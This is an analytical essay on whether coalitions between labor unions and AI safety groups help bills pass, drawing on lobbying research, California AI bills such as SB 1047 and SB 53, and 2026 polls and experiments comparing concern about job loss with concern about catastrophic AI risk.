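Most bills in Congress die in committee because the chair never takes them up. In *Prioritized Interests* (2017), later adapted into a *Journal of Politics* article, Lorenz tested whether a bill's supporters affect its chances at this stage. The sample was 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 for which the nonprofit Maplight had recorded organizations' public positions. Lorenz counted a bill as successful if a committee held a session to amend it or sent it on to the full House or Senate.

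Lorenz measured diversity using a list of 430 industries and causes. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. A bill's score is the number of interests that support it minus the number that oppose it.

Lorenz compared bills scoring one standard deviation below the average with bills scoring one standard deviation above it, a gap of about 18 interests. The higher-scoring bills were about nine percentage points more likely to get committee action, other things being equal. That is a substantial difference, since committees sent on only about 21% of the bills Maplight tracked, but few coalitions can find 18 new kinds of ally.

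Simply adding organizations didn't help. Lorenz's model gives an estimate of what one more supporter is worth to a bill whose supporters already outnumber its opponents:

- If the newcomer's interest is already on the list, the log-odds of committee action change by −0.016 for the larger lead, +0.022 for the extra attention and −0.018 because the sides are less evenly matched. The odds fall by about 1%.
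- If the newcomer brings a new interest, the same three changes apply, plus 0.033 for diversity. The odds rise by about 2%.

By this estimate, the first safety group to join a union's bill helps a little, and a second one in the same category doesn't help at all. The list also puts building trades unions and transportation unions in separate categories, so a bill can score well without any supporters outside organized labor.

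A bill's opponents matter as much as its supporters. Opponents of SB 7, California's 2025 bill on automated firing, ranged from hospitals to car washes, while those of SB 53 were nearly all technology and general business groups. A union backing a bill like SB 7 might gain more by dropping a clause that worries hospitals than by recruiting a safety group.

Lorenz thinks committee chairs look for signs of broad appeal because they have little time and don't want to spend it on bills that will fail later. The results mostly fit this explanation. Diverse support mattered more for the majority party's bills, which chairs are more willing to consider, and when no single party controlled both Congress and the White House. But among 140 minority-party bills from periods when the other party controlled both, those with more diverse support did worse. Lorenz suspected that this group was too small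 or too unusual to be reliable.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrated the idea with two Republican bills. More organizations opposed the 2017 tax cuts than supported them, but the opponents represented fewer interests, and the bill passed. Opponents of the bill to replace the Affordable Care Act were more diverse than its supporters, and that bill failed.

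### When many lobbyists are watching

Mixed coalitions are harder to run than uniform ones, and each member risks its reputation by working with an unlikely partner. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, asked when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The study covered 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Junk measured diversity by the range of economic and social interests in a coalition, and success by whether the coalition got the policy it wanted.

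More diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little. This difference depended on attention from other lobbyists, which is distinct from public attention. Junk argues that when many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry more about the reaction to a decision that lacks broad support. The pressure also gives coalition partners a reason to settle their differences and work harder.

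Junk would expect a mixed coalition to help on an issue like SB 1047, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors were fighting the bill. A technical bill on how developers report incidents might attract hardly any lobbyists. Safety groups might then do better alone, because they wouldn't have to agree on a position with unions that have little interest in the details.

### Comments on federal rules

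After Congress passes a law, a federal agency often has to write the detailed rules. It publishes a draft, invites comments and explains in the final rule how it responded to them. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar studied comments signed jointly by several organizations. She explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) that her sample covered about 350 rules proposed by some 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015.

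Dwidar measured influence with plagiarism-detection software. After removing headings, footnotes and common words, she looked for phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule. Some matches could have come from the agency's own draft, which comments often quote. She removed those quotations by hand from about 225 comments, and the results hardly changed.

Coalitions that combined different types of organization, such as a company and an advocacy group, had more influence. Dwidar called the size of the effect "really striking." Coalitions of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not have more influence. Her explanation is that different types of organization contribute different information, while partisan differences mostly make it harder to agree.

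The effect of money is less clear. In the 2019 interview, Dwidar said that coalitions with greater resources were no more influential. But the published paper, as described in the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), found that larger and better-resourced coalitions did have more influence. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) reached a similar result for groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, working in a coalition did not in itself predict influence, but the coalition's diversity and finances did.

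Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that few other groups were following. Dwidar and Junk measured different things, so their findings may both hold even though they seem to conflict. Any coalition may find it easier to change a rule when few other groups are competing to influence it, even if diversity is a bigger advantage on issues that attract many groups.

This research would become more relevant to AI if Congress passed a law like the Great American AI Act draft, which provided for federally licensed auditors. An agency would probably have to decide who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit covers. Safety groups may be better able than most unions to supply the technical detail that comments on such questions need.

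### Letters to California committees

Unions and safety groups have worked together more in California than in any other state, and California's records are unusually good. Legislative staff list the organizations that write to a committee for or against a bill, and lobbyists must report which bills they work on. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) uses both records to study 1,914 Assembly bills related to climate change from 2001 to 2020.

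Their diversity index combines the number of supporting letters with the variety of organizations that wrote them:

√(*S* + 1) × ln(*N* + 1)

*S* is the number of letters from organizations that aren't major lobbyists. *N* is the effective number of types of organization, which is lower when one type dominates. If six of ten letters come from energy companies and the other four each come from a different type, *N* is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 2.5, although there are five types.

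Cohen and colleagues estimated that a bill with an index of 0 had about a 52% chance of getting through committee, compared with 84% for a bill with an index of 7. A bill scores 0 if nobody writes in support, so this comparison is partly between having supporters and having none. The index also depends on both the number of letters and the variety of organizations sending them. A bill on energy efficiency reached 7 with 51 letters from an effective 1.6 types of organization, and one on small poultry farms reached it with 23 letters from an effective 3.2 types. When Cohen and colleagues measured variety separately from the number of letters, it was still strongly associated with getting through committee.

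Variety among supporters helped most when few major lobbyists had written in support, and made no difference once ten or more had. So a bill that already has a dozen large unions behind it might gain little from the letters of small safety groups, while a bill supported only by safety groups could gain more from a different kind of partner. Large unions that lobby regularly could also help because each letter from a major lobbyist multiplied a bill's odds of getting through committee by about 1.2.

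### Why the data can't settle cause and effect

Bills that are already likely to pass may attract more varied supporters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature considers 50 popular bills and 50 unpopular ones. It passes 60% of the popular bills and 20% of the unpopular ones, regardless of who supports them. Mixed coalitions form around 40 of the popular bills but only 10 of the unpopular ones.

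| | Mixed coalition | No mixed coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Popular bills passed | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Unpopular bills passed | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All bills passed | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Mixed coalitions appear to raise a bill's chances by 24 percentage points, even though they have no effect. Researchers try to avoid mistaking this kind of correlation for an effect by comparing bills that are alike in other ways. Lorenz accounted for the sponsor's party, the number of cosponsors and the number of groups lobbying, among other things. But mixed coalitions are also more likely to form when nobody is sure what a bill will do, and Lorenz had no good way to measure that uncertainty.

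The timing of endorsements also matters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 after the legislature's final vote, so its endorsement could not have helped the bill pass. Counting every eventual supporter would wrongly suggest that it did. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by using letters that committees received while considering the bill.

Another difficulty is how Lorenz defines success. SB 1047 and SB 7 would both count as successes because they got through their committees, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

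The measures also treat a coalition as having one aim. SB 1047 passed the legislature without the rule on cloud computing prices that Economic Security California Action, one of its three sponsors, had wanted. A study of which bills pass would count this as an equal success for all three sponsors.

### What each partner brings

The partners differ most in the number of people they represent. The AFL-CIO's unions have nearly 15 million workers, while the Future of Life Institute has just over 35 staff. Cohen and colleagues note that tax law also limits how much charities, but not unions, can lobby. This may be why the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 through a separate Action Fund.

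Unions have less money than business. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by Lee Drutman that corporations spent $34 on lobbying for every dollar spent by the groups that counterbalance them. A safety group's budget would barely change that ratio, so a safety group that helps a union's bill probably does so by contributing expertise or by showing that the bill has broad support.

Campaign contributions did not have a statistically reliable effect in Lorenz's study. The study measured contributions in units of $2.675 million, enough to give $5,000 to each of the 535 members of Congress. Only four political action committees (PACs) gave federal candidates that much in the 2013–14 election cycle, and none belonged to a union. The finding is weak evidence about the super PACs that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded, because super PACs buy their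 own advertising and don't give money to candidates. Donors who can threaten to spend millions against a lawmaker may have influence that Lorenz's measure does not capture.

Unions and safety advocates did some of their campaigning together before the November 2026 midterms, through the Guardrails Alliance's $5 million super PAC. But a shared endorsement is weak evidence that they agree about AI, because a union may choose a candidate for their record on wages or the right to organize. A primary between two pro-labor candidates who disagreed about frontier AI would be a better test. Data center construction would be a harder test, since a candidate who promised to halt it could win over National Nurses United and lose the building trades.

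### Who sets the agenda inside a coalition

For her later book, Dwidar tracked 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. In Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, she wrote that organizations with more resources and legitimacy are more likely to lead a coalition and control its decisions. Less powerful members can be left out of discussions of key issues. This supports Leicht's warning that safety groups would be junior partners, and it fits the earlier bargaining example.

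Dwidar also found that coalitions do better when they have settled who belongs, who leads and how they make decisions. Weaker partners can protect themselves by insisting on equal committee seats or rotating leadership. About 45% of the coalitions she tracked were informal and had no such rules. Unions and safety groups have mostly cooperated informally, by signing the same letters and supporting each other's bills.

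In these loose coalitions, a group's size seems to matter less than whether it writes the first draft. Safety groups sponsored SB 53, and much larger unions supported it without turning it into a jobs bill. The labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute published the April 2026 letter to Congress, and safety groups signed it even though it doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

Dwidar's method could test this more thoroughly. A researcher could take the demands that unions and safety groups published separately, such as the AFL-CIO's principles and the Future of Life Institute's model bill, and look for their wording in joint letters, successive drafts and final laws. Matching phrases would show whose clauses were kept and at what stage the others were dropped, though they wouldn't prove who had persuaded whom.

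## Polls and experiments on job loss and catastrophic risk

The warning that safety groups would be junior partners depends on job loss drawing attention away from catastrophic risk, whether among voters, in the text of a bill, or both. Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they worried about both dangers, and the main experiments found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's everyday harms. But when a survey makes people choose between the two concerns, far more choose jobs.

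### Concern about both

The best poll for comparing the two concerns is by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, because it asked about both in the same way. It asked American adults how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 80% considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. If 80% chose each goal, at least 60% must have chosen both. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, so respondents weren't simply calling every goal important.

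Answers about extinction depend much more on the question. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When Politico's pollster, Public First, asked people online how large the risk was, 17% said "almost certain," 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate," according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

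| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Significant risk or worse | 37% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Moderate risk or worse | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

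Public opinion may also have shifted between June and September, as warnings about rogue AI agents spread. But the two Politico figures come from the same people on the same days, so a writer can report either a majority or a minority by choosing a different cutoff.

Poll results also depend on how many options respondents are given. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development because AI was already "good enough," while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over full speed would probably accept a slowdown instead.

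### The AFL-CIO's poll

The AFL-CIO commissioned David Binder Research to survey working people on April 14–22, 2026, about the federation's own AI agenda, the Workers First Initiative. The Guardian's *US Workers Overwhelmingly Support Union-Backed Policies on AI, Poll Says* (2026) reported that 95% wanted a human involved in AI decisions. The AFL-CIO's press release, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, adds that 94% thought workers should know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had told them how or when AI monitored them.

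Support for human oversight was lower under another wording. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports 79% support for the statement that AI shouldn't be used without meaningful human oversight. That statement is harder to agree with than a request for a human in the process, because it would rule out some uses of AI altogether. The figures may also come from different surveys, since the federation drew on work by the polling group Data for Progress as well.

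A sponsor can also choose how to describe a result. The press release says working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" over either party to protect them from AI. *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, in People's World, reports that more voters trusted unions than anyone else, but that those voters were not a majority. Both descriptions can be accurate, because unions can be far ahead of the parties even if most voters don't choose them.

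The poll is reasonable evidence that these protections are popular. The AFL-CIO's press release reports a gap of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. But the published results don't compare these protections with rules for frontier developers, so they can't show whether workers would sooner give up the protections or the rules.

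The press release's only result for union households is that they were about equally likely to see AI as an issue of privacy (+62) and of freedom (+61), while political independents saw it mainly as a privacy issue (+61, against +22 for freedom). This result doesn't measure views on catastrophic risk. Union households can also include people who don't belong to a union, and an average would hide the split between construction workers and office workers. A poll of one union's members would be more useful to a safety group choosing allies.

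### Data centers

In May 2026, Gallup reported that 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In September, Kennedy (2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*) reported that opinion of data centers had worsened since January, though many people were unsure or knew little about them.

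Politicians have used such results to argue for broader limits on AI. Giella (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that midterm voters had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" in a speech urging Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Someone who opposes a nearby data center may be worried about electricity bills or the environment, both of which Kennedy's survey covered. That person might not object to a data center in another state or to the models trained there. Gallup's result shows that a campaign against local construction would find plenty of supporters, but it doesn't show how many of them a safety group could persuade to back a rule on frontier models.

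### Why a serious risk can come last

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic is a nonprofit that wants to mobilize the public on AI, and some of its staff helped write the Centre for Future Generations paper on AI messages. According to the Centre's paper, 57% of respondents worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI was also around 60% in various polls, so on this kind of question, jobs and loss of control worry about equal shares of people.

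In October 2025, Seismic's researchers tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst.

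The two results are compatible. Suppose a voter rates her worry about job loss at 9 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 8. She would tell a pollster that both concern her, but choose the message about jobs every time. If everyone were like her, the message about extinction would lose every comparison even though everyone was worried about extinction.

Polls that ask people to rate each worry separately rarely show how people rank them. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a May survey of 1,519 people, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. Making people choose between worries shows the ranking but can make a small difference look large.

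Transformer overstated Seismic's findings when it described existential risk as last on the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic group. Seismic's message test measured what would move people to act rather than what worries them. Existential risk also came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers treated weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophic risk, as a separate theme, and it did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

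In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A safety group might therefore persuade more people by talking about bioweapons than about an AI takeover.

Wording also affected the scores. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. Each theme had only three messages, so better writing might have raised the score for existential risk too, though the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

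Seismic's staff had no obvious reason to want existential risk to do badly, since they take the danger seriously and wrote that early warnings of it had moved them to act. They think it did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond better to harms they can relate to their own lives, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

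#### Believing in extinction without voting on it

The Argument's poll shows that expecting extinction may have little effect on a voter's priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, and about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top-two issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

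The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because someone can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly.

Job loss is less remote than catastrophic risk, but it may not move people to political action either. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to use job loss to win a ban on frontier research, because the plan depends on workers blaming AI instead of themselves.

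### Does reading about extinction distract people?

Polls show that concerns about job loss and catastrophic risk coexist, but they don't show how an increase in one affects the other. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different things to read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 participants in total. They tested a common complaint about AI safety advocates, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

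The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited the participants through the research platform Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. One group read five headlines with opening text about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and another read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.
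2. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.
3. Participants rated AI's risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

Here are the effects of reading about existential risk, in points on each scale:

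| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some effects would look real by chance. After they adjusted for this, only three effects were statistically reliable. The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously (+0.28 and +0.25) and, in Study 1, immediate harm as well (+0.18).

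The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. Its adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The same question showed a slight increase in the larger Study 3, so the drop was probably a fluke. Still, the results better support the article's cautious statement that there is no consistent evidence of distraction than the flat denial in its title.

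Zvi Mowshowitz cites the study in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which argues that concerns about AI usually reinforce each other. The study is good evidence against a large distraction effect but only weak evidence for reinforcement, because the increase in concern about immediate harm did not clearly hold up in Study 3.

The experiments are also a limited guide to politics. Participants read five headlines, which is far less exposure than years of campaigning would give them. They did so in 2024, before AI became a major issue in the midterms. The main results are ratings, which allow people to rate every risk as serious.

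### The reverse test

For a coalition with unions, the more important question is whether attention to job loss makes people care less about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the opposite, whether attention to extinction risk makes people care less about immediate harms. The two effects may differ because layoffs are familiar and personal, so they could distract people from a remote danger more easily than the reverse.

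Another researcher could use Hoes and Gilardi's published data to check whether reading about immediate harms changes how people rate existential risk, which is part of the reverse test. The article's regressions cover only the headlines about existential risk, but one group read only about immediate harms, and all the groups in Study 3 rated existential risk. The comparison still wouldn't isolate job loss, which the study counts as an immediate harm along with bias and misinformation. A better experiment would show some people news of AI layoffs, then make everyone choose between a law on layoff notices and one on audits of frontier AI.

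YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. AI's effect on jobs was a prominent issue for much of that time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. So widespread worry about work did not prevent liberals from becoming more afraid of extinction, though their fear might have grown even faster without it.

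### Do warnings about automation change what people want?

A coalition also needs worried people to support new policies. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang described three experiments in which American workers learned about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

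Anil Menon and Zhang (2025) returned to the subject in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, after ChatGPT had made the threat more familiar. They gave people different forecasts of when AI would transform work, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Even the nearest dates did little to change support for policies such as retraining or a basic income.

These experiments suggest that forecasts of mass unemployment won't create much demand for new laws by themselves. They are weaker evidence about the effect of actual layoffs, which change people's income as well as their beliefs. The Argument's poll hints that this effect may be different. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two already most exposed to AI. Voters also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused widespread problems, though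 people often change their minds about a policy once they learn what it costs.

### From opinion to legislation

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that people talk about the harms they feel now, but "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. The polls support him. A voter can worry about layoffs without worrying less about extinction, but a bill has room for only so many provisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI's risks, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

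One provision can therefore displace another even if worry about job loss doesn't reduce worry about catastrophic risk. Suppose Congress passed a law on layoff notices that left out frontier AI audits. Members could tell voters they had acted on AI, and few voters would check whether the law included audits, because few rank AI among their top issues. The Centre for Future Generations paper cites research showing that elites and institutions shape policy more than public demand does on issues voters don't consider important. That gives lobbyists and bill drafters more say over which provisions survive.

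The paper also describes how everyday worries about AI could lead to rules that later apply to catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. The paper warns, however, that lawmakers might stop at shallow measures such as age limits.

Job loss seems less likely to help in this way, even though it did best in the message test. Preventing a chatbot from harming a child requires examining the chatbot, but a law on layoffs can work without anyone examining the model. For example, California's SB 951 requires employers to say more about AI in layoff notices, and regulators can enforce it without learning how a developer tests its models for bioweapons risks.

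However, voters can support safety rules even if they fear unemployment more than extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Support that broad must include many people who worry mainly about their jobs. An experiment could test whether they would still insist on those standards after winning protection at work. It could tell half its participants that Congress had just passed strong job protections, then ask everyone how much they cared about audits of frontier developers.
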